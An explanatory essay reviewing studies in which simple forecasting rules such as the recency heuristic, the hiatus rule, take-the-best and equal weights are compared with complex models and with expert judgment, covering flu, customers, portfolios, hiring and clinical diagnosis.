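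The hardest inputs to hand over to a machine are those that someone has to judge. Katsikopoulos describes a fast-and-frugal tree for soldiers at military checkpoints, who must decide whether an approaching car is a threat. One of its questions concerns "threat cues", meaning any information that makes the car seem suspicious. Software can apply the tree, but the soldier still has to notice what is suspicious, which the tree does not define. Some of Lichtman's 13 statements also require judgment, such as whether a candidate is charismatic, while others, such as those on economic growth, can be checked against records. A language model will also answer the charisma question, but with so few presidential elections to test against, it would be difficult to show whether its answers were better or worse than Lichtman's. These answers can decide the prediction. In 2016 Lichtman needed six false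 statements to predict that the Democrats would lose the White House and found exactly six, including the statement that Hillary Clinton was charismatic or a national hero.

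## What was compared in the studies that simple rules won?

In the best-known studies where simple rules beat complex models, researchers calculated each rule's predictions from stored records, such as doctor visits, purchases or share prices. These rules didn't even need the kind of judgment that Lichtman's election forecast does, where a person has to decide whether a candidate is charismatic.

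### Flu

Google Flu Trends used searches to estimate the share of visits to American doctors that were for flu. Its engineers chose 45 variables from 50 million search queries and fitted them to data from 2003 to 2007. On the following year's data, the estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency. Katsikopoulos and colleagues point out that a high correlation can hide large errors. Forecasts of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with outcomes of 12, 13, 14 and 15, though each forecast is 10 too low.

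In 2009 Google Flu Trends failed to predict the swine flu, which broke out in spring, because flu had always peaked in winter in its training data. Google then raised the number of variables to about 160. The new version overestimated doctor visits for flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. Google shut the program down in 2015 after two more updates.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared the program with the recency heuristic in every week for which Google had published a prediction, from March 2007 to August 2015. Their main measure was the mean absolute error, the average gap between forecast and outcome. It was 0.20 percentage points for the heuristic and 0.38 for Google. Always predicting that nobody would see a doctor about flu gave an error of 1.80. In each of the country's ten regions, the heuristic was closer than Google in most weeks.

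The researchers also tested a linear regression on the same single number. It multiplies last week's figure by one constant and adds another, and the researchers re-estimated both constants every week. Its error was also 0.20, so the heuristic can't have beaten Google only because it had nothing to estimate. The heuristic and the regression both used the CDC's latest count of actual visits, while Google used searches because it wanted an estimate without the CDC's delay of about a week. The study therefore tested doctors' reports against search data as much as it tested simplicity against complexity.

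The heuristic also had some help from hindsight. The CDC revises its figures after each week ends, and the main analysis used the final figures, which nobody had when the forecast was due. Katsikopoulos and colleagues reran the test with the figures that the CDC first reported:

| Forecast | Error with final figures | Error with first-reported figures |
|---|---|---|
| Recency heuristic | 0.20 | 0.27 |
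| Regression on last week's figure | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Google Flu Trends | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Always zero | 1.80 | 1.94 |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because first reports are missing for most of the summer in three of the years. Google still comes last of the three real forecasts. The regression now has a smaller average error than the heuristic, although in the median week its error was 1.2 times the heuristic's.

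Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) answered the journal's four commentaries on the study in *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*. One commentator, Castle, analysed a series that moves around an average until the average suddenly shifts without the forecaster noticing. If flu visits hover around 2% and then jump to around 5%, the recency heuristic has no systematic error from the next week on, while the model that would have been best without the jump keeps pulling its forecasts back towards 2%. Castle's proof is about two formulas, and it explains why copying the latest figure works after a sudden change. Castle also cited cases in which complex models adapted to change better than simple ones.

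Two of the other commentaries recommended averaging several models so that their errors partly cancel. Katsikopoulos and colleagues doubted that averaging would help with an unexpected shock such as the swine flu. They were more receptive to a proposal by Green to add part of the latest trend to the recency heuristic:

forecast = last week + a × (last week − the week before).

If flu accounted for 2% of visits two weeks ago and 3% last week, the plain heuristic (a = 0) forecasts 3%. Assuming that the rise continues in full (a = 1) gives 4%. Katsikopoulos and colleagues estimated a = 0.44 from data for 2004 to 2007, which gives 3.44%. For the weeks of the original test, *Reply to commentaries* reports errors of 0.17 for the fitted version, 0.19 for the full trend and 0.20 for the plain heuristic. The paper calls the improvement slight, but the fitted version's error was about 13% lower than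 the plain heuristic's. The most accurate forecast in the whole exchange therefore came from a rule with one number fitted to past data.

Gigerenzer draws a larger lesson from the flu study in *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, a book excerpt in Behavioral Scientist. He calls the recency heuristic a "brain algorithm" and presents the study alongside his claim that human intelligence evolved to deal with uncertainty. He also anticipates the reply that algorithms have improved since 2015, and answers that the principle covers any algorithm that relies on past data to forecast an "indeterminable future". The recency heuristic is one of those algorithms, since it uses one week of past data. The flu study is evidence about how much past data to use, and which records, but not about whether a person or a machine should make the forecast.

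### Customers

A shop whose customers sign no contract can't be certain that one has left. In 2008, Markus Wübben and Florian von Wangenheim compared two ways of guessing which customers were still active. Under the hiatus rule, customers count as active if they have bought something in the last nine months and inactive otherwise. The Pareto/NBD model uses each customer's past purchases to estimate how often they buy and how likely they are to have left for good.

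Managers at an airline and a clothing firm had set the nine-month cutoff. The researchers fitted the model to the first half of the data and tested both methods on the later behavior of at least 2,330 customers per firm. Katsikopoulos and colleagues report that the rule misclassified 23% of the airline's customers and the model 27%. For the clothing firm, the rule misclassified 17% and the model 25%. The two methods tied for an online CD shop.

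Managers used the rule before any academic tested it, but a computer was probably already applying it, so this probably wasn't a contest between managers and a model. Von Wangenheim's (2007) slide deck *Quantitative Service Research* reproduces a conversation with a retailer about how the firm picked customers for its mailings. "Oh, that's done using the customer database, and our past experience," the retailer said. After nine months without a purchase, the firm changed the customer's status to inactive. The firm may have chosen nine months from past experience, but nobody needed to judge each customer.

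Florian Artinger, von Wangenheim, Gigerenzer and a colleague later tested the hiatus rule on 60 data sets, in a paper in the American Marketing Association's *2018 AMA Winter Academic Conference*. Twenty-four of the data sets concerned retail, and the rest covered events such as hospital admissions, droughts, terrorist attacks and sports titles. The researchers compared the rule with random forests, logistic regression and two models of the Pareto/NBD type. They split each data set in time, and every method predicted the second half from the first. They scored the methods by balanced accuracy, which is the average of a method's accuracy on active cases and its accuracy on inactive cases.

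The hiatus rule had the highest average score, but it was the best method in only 60% of the data sets. It did well on tornadoes and badly on the Eurovision Song Contest, where the order of performance matters far more than how recently a country won. The scoring may also have favoured the rule, because the complex models classified a case as active when its predicted probability was above one half. That cut-off suits overall accuracy better than balanced accuracy when one outcome is rare. The paper reports that the results stayed qualitatively the same with the best cut-offs.

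They present the study as help with deciding when practitioners should use "computerized methods" and when "their own human judgement". Neither of the methods they compared involved human judgment in the individual cases. The hiatus rule was as computerized as the random forest, and practitioners can follow the advice to use it where recency matters by changing one line of a program.

The hiatus rule did less well in later tests. Holtrop and Wieringa (2020), in *Timing Customer Reactivation Initiatives*, found that it misjudged either frequent or infrequent buyers in two of their three data sets. The rule would still count a weekly buyer who stopped eight months ago as active, but by October it would count someone who buys one present every December as lost. Holtrop and Wieringa's own method, which tracks the usual gap between each customer's purchases and signals when the current gap is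 abnormally long, predicted activity better than the rule on all three data sets. In a field test at a greetings and gifts firm, mailings timed by this method raised customer activity by 1.9 percentage points compared with the firm's existing policy.

In *A generalised comparison of Pareto/NBD based forecasts*, the fitted models also beat the simple rules at forecasting how much a customer would buy, spotting active customers, and picking out the best ones. The hiatus rule became known for its success at spotting active customers, but whether it beats a fitted model seems to depend on the data set and on how well the model suits the problem.

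### Twenty data sets

In 1999, Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran the broadest of the early contests. They took 20 data sets, ten of them from a textbook on regression, and turned each into a series of paired comparisons, such as which of two Chicago high schools has the higher drop-out rate. Earlier researchers had tested regression on new data but had not done the same for tallying. Czerlinski and colleagues corrected this by fitting every method on one half of the data and testing it on the other.

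Collins reports in *Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and the ABC Research Group's Simple Heuristics* that when the researchers fitted the methods to all the data, multiple regression got 77% of the comparisons right and take-the-best got 75%. On new data, regression fell to 68% and take-the-best to 71%. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, tallying also beat regression on average, and take-the-best used 2.4 cues per comparison, while tallying and regression used 7.7.

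Collins also describes conditions that helped the simple rules. The regression received only the direction of each cue, and when it got the actual values, it tied with take-the-best at 76%. Most of the data sets were small, with only two having more than 100 examples and many having between 10 and 30. In a later round, Bayesian networks, which model how the cues depend on each other, beat take-the-best by three percentage points. So take-the-best did about as well as good statistical methods on small data sets while using much less information.

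In 2003 Nick Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best with stronger machine-learning methods at judging which of two German cities is larger. They tested a neural network, a program that builds decision trees, and two methods that compare each new case with stored ones. Take-the-best matched or beat them all when the methods learned from up to 40% of the cities, and fell behind when they learned from more. In 2006 Brighton noticed that Chater's team had included the training cities in the test, which favours methods that memorise. When he tested the methods only on cities they had not seen, take-the-best won at every sample size.

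No person judged any schools or cities in these comparisons. The only human predictions on record were about how the methods would perform. Gigerenzer and Brighton recall asking audiences at their talks how close take-the-best would come to regression. Experienced decision theorists consistently guessed that it would do 5 to 10 points worse, and none guessed that it would do better.

### Banks and investments

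The bank-failure study was closer to a draw between the simple rule and the statistical model. The researchers consulted economists at the Bank of England, built a fast-and-frugal tree, and used it to predict which banks failed in the 2008 financial crisis. The published version is *Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2021). Katsikopoulos and colleagues describe the tree as competitive with logistic regression, the standard tool. In the Bank's 2014 edition, Aikman and colleagues also call the two comparable and recommend the tree because it is simpler and easier to explain. They report a stronger result for single indicators, which often predicted the failure of individual banks better than more complex measures did.

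DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal versus Naive Diversification*, compared equal division, the rule Markowitz is said to have used for his own pension, with 14 models for choosing a portfolio, using seven sets of market data. They scored the results by turnover, return adjusted for the investor's dislike of risk, and the Sharpe ratio, which divides a portfolio's extra return by how much that return fluctuates. None of the models was consistently better than equal division.

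The estimates the models need explain much of this. For 25 assets, Markowitz's original method needs 25 average returns, 25 variances and 300 covariances, 350 numbers in all. For 50 assets it needs 1,325. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* found, in simulations based on the American stock market, that the method and its refinements would need about 3,000 months of data to beat equal division with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50.

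Six thousand months is 500 years, and Gigerenzer likes to say that investors can switch to the mathematical model in the year 2500. Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, calls this "a great story" that gets messier when you look closely at the research. The 500 years come from a simulation with 50 assets, and finding a model "not consistently better" is weaker than finding it worse. Even so, the study is good evidence that a theoretically optimal method can lose its advantage when its inputs are estimates. It doesn't test fund managers or private investors who pick shares by judgment.

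This is how the main studies compare:

| Study | Rule and what applied it | Opponent | Result | Did a person make the predictions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu, 2007–2015 | Recency, calculated from CDC records | Google Flu Trends; regression on one number | Beat Google, 0.20 to 0.38; level with the regression | No |
| Customers of three firms | Hiatus rule, calculated from purchase records | Pareto/NBD model | Two wins and a tie | No, but managers set the nine months |
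| 60 data sets on recurring events | Hiatus rule, calculated from past events | Random forest, logistic regression, two customer models | Best on average, and best in 60% of the sets | No |
| 20 data sets of paired comparisons | Take-the-best and tallying, run on stored cues | Multiple regression | Take-the-best won 71% to 68%; tied at 76% when regression had full numbers | No |
| Bank failures in 2008 | Fast-and-frugal tree, run on bank data | Logistic regression | About level | No, but economists advised on the tree |
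| Investment portfolios | Equal division, calculated from market data | 14 portfolio models | No model consistently better | No |

### Why a simple rule can win

It seems odd that a method can improve by ignoring information. The usual explanation divides a method's expected squared error into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias and variance describe a method's predictions when it is fitted many times, each time to a different sample of data from the same situation. Bias is the gap between the method's average prediction and the true value. Variance is how much the predictions scatter around their average from one sample to the next. Noise is the unpredictable part of the outcome, which is the same for every method.

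Suppose that a shop's expected sales next week are 10 crates. A crude rule always predicts 12. Its bias is 2, so its squared bias is 4, and since it never changes its prediction, its variance is 0. A fitted model predicts 11 on average, which is a squared bias of only 1. But its predictions swing from 8 to 14 depending on which past weeks the modeller happened to have, and their variance is 5. Leaving out noise, the two errors are

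crude rule: 4 + 0 = 4

fitted model: 1 + 5 = 6.

The fitted model is closer to the truth on average, but the crude rule still predicts better. The rule's advantage shrinks as data accumulate. If doubling the number of weeks halves the variance, as it does for a simple average, the model's error falls to 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 and the model predicts better than the rule. The rule's bias stays at 2 however much data the shop collects.

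Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same pattern with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves to random samples of 30 days. Curves of a higher degree can bend more often, and each added degree brought the curve closer to the 30 days. Predictions for other days improved up to the fourth degree and then got worse, because the more flexible curves were also fitting random variation in the sample, a problem called overfitting. In a second example, they invented a temperature pattern with a known third-degree curve. A second-degree curve, which is too simple to match it, predicted better than a tenth-degree curve that could match it exactly.

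Take-the-best benefits in the same way, because it doesn't have to estimate how the cues depend on each other. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared it with a version that takes these dependencies into account when ordering the cues. The plain version won in one artificial environment and lost in another, even though it had no bias there. Differences in variance drove both results. Ignoring information therefore helps when the estimates would have been bad, which isn't always the case.

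The arithmetic is the same whether a person or a computer makes the prediction. Always predicting 12 crates gives an error of 4 either way. Experts also learn from limited samples. A doctor who has seen 30 cases of a disease and tries to weigh ten symptoms faces the same estimation problem as a regression on 30 cases. This is a good argument for the doctor to use a simple rule, and an equally good one for programming a computer with a simple rule.

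Variance doesn't explain every win. In the 60 data sets, sample size made no difference to whether the hiatus rule came out ahead. That depended on whether the other variables in the complex models added information beyond recency. Often they added little, because people who have bought recently also tend to have bought often.

Recency also needs a separate explanation, because the rule does depend on chance. Katsikopoulos and colleagues say it has zero variance because it has no constants to estimate. But last week's figure includes random fluctuation, which the forecast copies. If flu stayed around a fixed level with independent random noise each week, the recency heuristic would have twice the expected squared error of a forecaster who knew that level, because its error would include the noise from both last week and this week. It does well with flu because the level moves, and last week's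 figure is the best guide to where it has moved. This supports Gigerenzer's view that rules have to suit their environments. In a stable, noisy situation, a long average would do better than recency, and it is almost as simple.

### What the wins establish

The studies show that anyone who offers a complex forecasting system should first have to test it against simple rules. Google did not report such a test for its flu program, and even the simplest one would have shown a serious problem. Katsikopoulos and colleagues also cite broader evidence from a 2015 review by Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong of 97 comparisons between simple and complex forecasting methods, in which complexity increased the error by 27% on average. The result surprised many statisticians and economists, and this research deserves credit for establishing simple rules as serious competitors.

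The six studies in the table are weak evidence about whether the machine-learning forecasters of 2026 still lose to simple rules. None of them includes a model trained on many data sets at once, and the last version of Google's flu program dates from 2014. In their commentary on the flu study, Ben Taieb and Taylor wrote that machine learning often has trouble beating simple rules, especially when the series is "short and highly noisy". They also suggested that models trained on many data sets might do better in changing conditions, because such models can use data from other series when the one being forecast is short. That would reduce the estimation problem that lets simple rules win. Katsikopoulos and colleagues agreed that researchers should test this.

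They are even weaker as evidence about people, because no people took part. One source that Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite does include human forecasters. William Sherden concluded in 1998 that economists beat simple rules on stable quantities such as government spending but lost to them on volatile ones such as interest rates.

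## How do people do against simple rules on the same cases?

Sherden's economists are an exception in the research on simple rules because they made their own forecasts. Psychologists have compared people's judgments with those of rules since the 1950s, mostly on cases that recur with the same sort of information, such as patients with test results or applicants with grades. They call it clinical judgment when an expert combines the information in her head and mechanical judgment when a fixed formula does.

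Meehl's 1954 book, which started this research, reviewed 20 such studies and concluded that formulas made better decisions than people (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016, *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*). In Grove's 136 later comparisons, the formula won 89% of those that were not ties. Ties also favour the formula in practice, since it costs almost nothing to apply.

Research on heuristics and research on human error both support the view that simple rules do well on repeated cases with known cues, although people usually treat the two as rival schools. As Collins notes in Behavioral Scientist, many of the formulas that beat human judgment in Meehl's work were themselves simple tallies.

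### Adding up the cues

The psychologist Robyn Dawes tested simple rules against both experts and regression. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), he calls a weighted sum of cues "improper" if its weights aren't fitted to outcomes. The weights may be equal, based on someone's intuition, or random.

Dawes tested equal weights on data from graduate students in psychology at the University of Oregon. He put each student's entrance test score, college grades and the selectivity of their college on a common scale, based on how far each was above or below average, and added them up. The sum had a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings that the faculty later gave the students, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the faculty ratings, but that figure covers only 23 of the 111 students,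 because the committee had changed its rating scale slightly from year to year.

Dawes and his colleague Corrigan made the same comparison on four other tasks. They also drew 10,000 sets of random weights for each task, fixing only whether each cue counted for or against. In the table, "model of the judge" means a formula that imitates a judge's ratings. The regression figures come from testing on new cases.

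| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists telling psychosis from neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students predicting others' grades | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Oregon students predicting the same grades | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Admissions committee at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
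| Laboratory task with ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

Equal weights beat the average judge in all five tasks and beat regression in three of the four tasks with a regression figure. In those three, comparing people only with a complex model would have left out the best method. The judges in the second and third rows were students, so only the first and fourth rows compare the rules with people doing their own jobs.

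Random weights do so well because sums of the same cues resemble each other, as long as each cue counts in the right direction. Suppose X and Y are unrelated cues on a common scale, and one person calculates X + 2Y while another calculates 2X + Y. They disagree about which cue matters more, yet their totals have a correlation of 0.80. Moderate errors in the weights therefore make little difference, and Dawes quotes the advice to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add".

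Dawes thinks that experts are good at judging the separate features of a case and bad at combining them. In a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, scored several features of each biopsy, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but the scores for the separate features did predict survival when Einhorn combined them in a regression.

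Experts did better in bank lending. In a 1976 study by Robert Libby, 43 loan officers judged whether each of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, as half of them did. The officers saw five financial ratios that they had asked for. On average, they classified 74% of the firms correctly, slightly more than the formulas that imitated them. But a rule that used only the ratio of assets to liabilities classified 80% correctly. Only nine officers did better, and three tied with it.

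In *The surprising power of simple predictions*, Harford (2026) retells Dawes's most popular example, the rule that couples who make love more often than they argue tend to be happy. The rule fitted 28 of 30 happy couples and all 12 unhappy ones. No counsellor or friend judged the same couples, so the example is good evidence that two cues can be enough, but not that the rule is more accurate than a person's judgment.

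### Random weights against hiring experts

Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, tested random weights against professionals. They used a consulting firm's records of 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies, evaluated by psychologists with doctorates and training in this kind of assessment. Interviews, group discussions and tests produced ratings on seven dimensions, such as leadership and motivation, which a psychologist then combined into one overall rating. Supervisors later rated the candidates' job performance.

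Yu and Kuncel replaced only the last step. In each of 10,000 runs, they drew seven random weights between 0 and 0.5 and used them to combine every candidate's ratings. In a second simulation, they drew new weights for each candidate, so leadership might count heavily for one person and hardly at all for the next. The table shows how strongly each method's results correlated with job performance.

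| Method | Company A (231 candidates) | Company B, 1980–88 (195) | Company B, 1989–99 (421) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists' overall rating | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| New random weights for each candidate, average | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Same random weights for everyone, average | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Simple sum of the seven ratings | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Best-fitting weights | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
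| Share of the 10,000 consistent sets that beat the psychologists | 77% | 100% | 100% |

At Company B, the psychologists did about as well as a method that used new random weights for each candidate, and all 10,000 sets of weights that stayed the same for every candidate beat them. At Company A, the psychologists nearly tied with the consistent sets, so the size of the gap depends on the setting. The best-fitting weights look better here than they would in use, because Yu and Kuncel fitted and tested them on the same candidates. The simple sum was not fitted to the candidates, and it beat the psychologists in all three samples.

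The rules still needed people to score the interviews and discussions. Like Einhorn's doctors, the psychologists seem to have collected useful information and then wasted part of it. A company could make better use of their skills by having them rate the seven dimensions and adding up the ratings in a spreadsheet.

### Measuring what the judge adds

A judge might know things that no sum of the cues contains. She might notice that two symptoms are alarming only in combination, or that a candidate with excellent scores has lied about a degree. Psychologists measure this extra with the lens model equation. It compares two formulas, one fitted to the outcomes and one fitted to the judge's ratings, and then looks at what both leave unexplained:

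judge's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Suppose an admissions officer predicts students' grades from their test scores, school marks and references.

- **Rₑ, predictability,** is the correlation between the students' actual grades and the best weighted sum of the three cues. It is low if grades depend mostly on things that the cues don't cover.
- **Rₛ, consistency,** is the correlation between the officer's ratings and the weighted sum that best imitates them. It is 1 if she always weighs the cues in the same way.
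- **G, linear knowledge,** is the correlation between the two sums. It is 1 if the officer gives the cues the same relative weight as they deserve.
- **C, unmodelled knowledge,** is the correlation between what the two sums miss. It is positive if students whom she rates higher than her usual weights would suggest also do better than the cues would suggest.

Let G be 0.7, Rₑ 0.6, Rₛ 0.8 and C 0.1. The first part of the equation gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.336. The two square roots in the second part are 0.8 and 0.6, so that part gives 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.048. The officer's accuracy is the sum, 0.384.

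The sum that imitates the officer, a model of the judge, is perfectly consistent but has no unmodelled knowledge, so its accuracy is G × Rₑ = 0.42. It is more accurate than she is, even though it was built entirely from her judgments. The officer can beat it only if her unmodelled knowledge adds more than the 0.42 − 0.336 = 0.084 she loses through inconsistency, which requires a C above 0.084 / 0.48 = 0.175.

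Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, worked out this condition and tested it on the psychologists in the first row of Dawes's table. Meehl had asked 29 of them to judge from a personality questionnaire whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. Meehl chose this task because clinicians believed that the pattern of the eleven scores mattered, so a simple sum should have been a poor substitute for their judgment. The average psychologist's judgments correlated 0.28 with the diagnosis, and the predictions of the average model of a psychologist correlated 0.31. The models also did better than the psychologists when Goldberg fitted them to a small set of cases and tested them on new ones.

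Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists reversed the result. The average reached 0.35, slightly ahead of the linear model built from it, at 0.33. When many people rate the same patient, their errors partly cancel, while any insight they share remains. The average therefore contained some human insight that the linear model missed, but not enough to beat the best simple rule. That rule, which added three of the eleven scores and subtracted two others, reached 0.44, and the most accurate single psychologist reached 0.39.

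Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, combined 31 studies of this kind, covering 49 tasks in fields such as medicine, business and education. They did not estimate C but cite an average of 0.08 from earlier research. Putting their averages into the equation gives a judge's accuracy of 0.39, the same as the average they measured directly. The last column below gives the C a judge would need to tie with the model.

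| Judge | G | Rₑ | Rₛ | C | Judge's accuracy | Model's accuracy | C needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions officer in the example | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Goldberg's average psychologist | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| All 29 psychologists' ratings averaged | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Average of the 2013 meta-analysis | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.24 |

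On these averages, the typical judge has about a third of the unmodelled knowledge she would need. But Kaufmann and colleagues estimate that judges' accuracy varies widely, from 0.21 to 0.57 across the middle 80% of tasks, and that their linear knowledge ranges from 0.34 to 0.91. Overall, experts were no more accurate than students (0.37 against 0.40), although the two groups mostly did different tasks.

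Kaufmann and Wittmann measured the gain from replacing judges with models of those judges in 52 tasks. The average gain in correlation was 0.07 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.13). They counted 42 tasks in which the model did better, though the gain rounds to zero in several of them. Gains in individual tasks ranged from −0.19, where the judges clearly did better, to 0.73, in a task where eight students guessed other people's attitudes from interviews. Correcting for measurement error raised the average gain to 0.23 in a slightly smaller set of tasks. An earlier meta-analysis by Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth (2008) also found that models did better on average, though results differed widely between tasks.

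For experts alone, the gain was only 0.03 and its confidence interval included zero, which is weak evidence that a model of an expert beats the expert. But such a model is fairly easy to beat, because it copies the expert's mistaken weights along with the good ones. In Dawes's table, equal weights beat the judges by 0.06 to 0.29, a larger margin in every row than that of the judges' models. The loan officers did about as well as their models, but a single ratio was more accurate than they were.

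The judges beat their models most clearly in a 1963 study in which they estimated people's IQs from Rorschach inkblot test scores. The ten clinicians beat their models by 0.14 to 0.17, but five students beat theirs by 0.19, so the advantage can't have come from clinical experience. The study had only 30 profiles with ten cues each, too few for reliable estimates.

Gigerenzer could object that the lens model is unfair to people who use heuristics. A doctor might follow the heart-attack tree from the Michigan hospital exactly. The tree's third question matters only after certain answers to the first two, so a weighted sum would imitate her imperfectly, and she would look inconsistent in the lens model equation. But if her tree predicted better than a weighted sum, its advantage would show up in C. The low average for C suggests that few judges use such rules, or that their rules rarely predict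 much better than a weighted sum.

### Cases where the judge knows more

Dawes found no study in which clinical judgment beat statistical prediction when both used the same coded information. This comparison is a fair test of whether people or formulas combine information better, but it leaves out any advantage people have in gathering it. A doctor sees that the patient is sweating, and a judge hears how a defendant answers questions. Defenders of human judgment can reasonably say that the studies withheld this information from the experts.

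The hiring psychologists did worse than the sum of the seven ratings, even though, as Yu and Kuncel note, they had probably seen candidates' résumés and spoken to some of them. Yu and Kuncel also cite research in which people who got more information became more confident without always becoming more accurate. Experts do sometimes know a rare fact that a formula leaves out and that should override it, such as a serious red flag in someone's past. But Yu and Kuncel suspect that experts see such red flags too often, and that the resulting errors cancel out the cases in which they are right.

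American judges who decide whether to release a defendant before trial also have more information than a checklist uses, yet they did worse than the two-cue rule for missed court dates, which Jongbin Jung and colleagues published in 2020. This is good evidence because the judges were doing their real job, but the comparison is harder than Goldberg's. Jailed defendants can't miss a court date, so researchers have to estimate what they would have done if released. If a judge jailed someone for a good reason that isn't in the records, the estimate will be too favourable to the rule. Judges may also have been trying to prevent new crimes, not only missed court dates.

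A similar problem affects hiring and admissions, and it can make experts look worse than they are. Supervisors can rate only the people a company hired. If the company relied on the psychologists' overall ratings, it turned down most of the candidates they rated badly, so the data contain few of their correct rejections. Suppose a psychologist's ratings would correlate at 0.30 with performance among all applicants, and hiring cuts the spread of the ratings to 60% of what it was. Among those hired, the correlation would be only about 0.19. The simple sum would lose accuracy too, but probably less, because nobody used it to select people.

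This could explain part of the gap in Yu and Kuncel's results and in the Oregon admissions study. It can't explain the results of Goldberg's psychologists, the students who predicted grades, or Libby's loan officers, because none of them had chosen the cases they judged.

### Doctors who learned from the formula

The heart-attack tree beat the doctors, but the research behind it also gives the best support for Gigerenzer's advice to train the experts. *What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?* (Green and Mehr, 1997) describes how doctors responded to the probability chart that came before the tree. The chart's formula used seven variables to calculate the probability that a patient's heart was short of blood (Hagen, 1997, an editorial on the study).

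Green and Mehr gave the junior doctors at a small rural hospital cards with the formula's probabilities every other week. The cards made no difference. The doctors had changed their habits at least six months earlier, after someone explained the tool at a departmental meeting. The odds that a patient would go to coronary care had fallen to about a sixth of their earlier level. If 90 patients in 100 went before, about 60 would go after a fall of that size.

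The doctors also became more accurate. With or without the cards, they matched the formula's best results, both in the share of patients with a real heart problem whom they sent to coronary care and in the share of other patients whom they kept out of it. Green and Mehr suggest that the explanation had drawn the doctors' attention to the factors that mattered, and that they no longer needed the probabilities.

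The study shows that people can learn to do as well as a formula, at least for a while and in one hospital. After the doctors learned which cues a formula used, they improved until they matched it. The study covered 292 patients over several periods, but it had no comparison group of doctors who weren't told about the cues, so something else might have contributed to the improvement. It is not evidence that trained people do better than a formula.

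### Experts with good feedback

Some experts do develop reliable intuitions. Kahneman and Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies firefighters and other professionals at work, argued in a 2009 paper that this requires a situation with regular patterns and long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighters and chess players often have both, while people who pick shares or predict politics do not.

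The meta-analyses can't refute this defence, because both exclude studies in which the judges received feedback. Kaufmann and colleagues argue that managers and doctors seldom learn whether their judgments were right, so studies with feedback would give a misleading picture of everyday work. Excluding those studies is reasonable for estimating how the average professional does, but it makes the averages of little use for judging what people can achieve in good conditions.

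Weather forecasters do get regular feedback in their work, and the meta-analyses include a few of them. In a 1997 study, two experts and two students forecast temperatures with a correlation of 0.96 and rainfall or snowfall with a correlation of 0.71 to 0.74. Replacing them with models of their own judgments did not improve accuracy in any of the four tasks. Goldberg's equation predicts this tie, since a judge who weighs the cues with near-perfect consistency makes nearly the same forecasts as her model. This is modest evidence from only four forecasters, but it suggests that human judgment under the best conditions ties with a linear formula.

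Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting expert intuition, regular patterns and quick feedback, also fit badly with the stable-world principle. Situations that meet these conditions are fairly stable, and Gigerenzer expects complex algorithms to do best there. He wants to leave situations with weak or shifting patterns to experts, but experts have less chance to learn from experience in those situations, so the case for trusting their intuition is weaker.

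Experience can mislead people even when they see outcomes. Dawes describes a waiter who expects certain customers to tip badly, gives them less attention and gets a bad tip. An admissions officer sees the students she admitted do well, and may credit her own judgment for what the university taught them. Dawes suggests that clinicians write down predictions about their own patients in advance and count how many come true.

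### Rules that people will use

A formula can't improve decisions if people refuse to use it. People resist tools they don't understand, as the Michigan doctors did with their chart. In surveys that Yu and Kuncel cite, people also called mechanical methods impersonal, unfair and even unethical. Yu and Kuncel are reluctant to recommend replacing experts altogether, and they suggest several compromises. The experts could choose the weights and let a program apply them, or the company could average several experts' ratings. A program could also screen the candidates and leave experts to choose among the best.

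A simple rule can overcome the objection that a tool is hard to understand, but some resistance comes from holding formulas to a higher standard than people. Dawes knew of one hospital that tried Goldberg's formula for telling psychosis from neurosis and then dropped it because it made obvious errors, although no psychologist had beaten it on that task. A university dean dismissed a formula with a correlation of about 0.4, twice that of the admissions committee, by saying "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that the dean was assuming someone could predict the rest, when much of a young person's career may depend on chance.

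In 1970, Dawes proposed a points system for deciding which departments at Oregon should lose graduate fellowships. Colleagues told him that nobody could systematise human judgment. Six months later, the committee adopted a points system because it had realised that it could not defend cutting fellowships by intuition.

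## Do people beat simple rules when conditions change?

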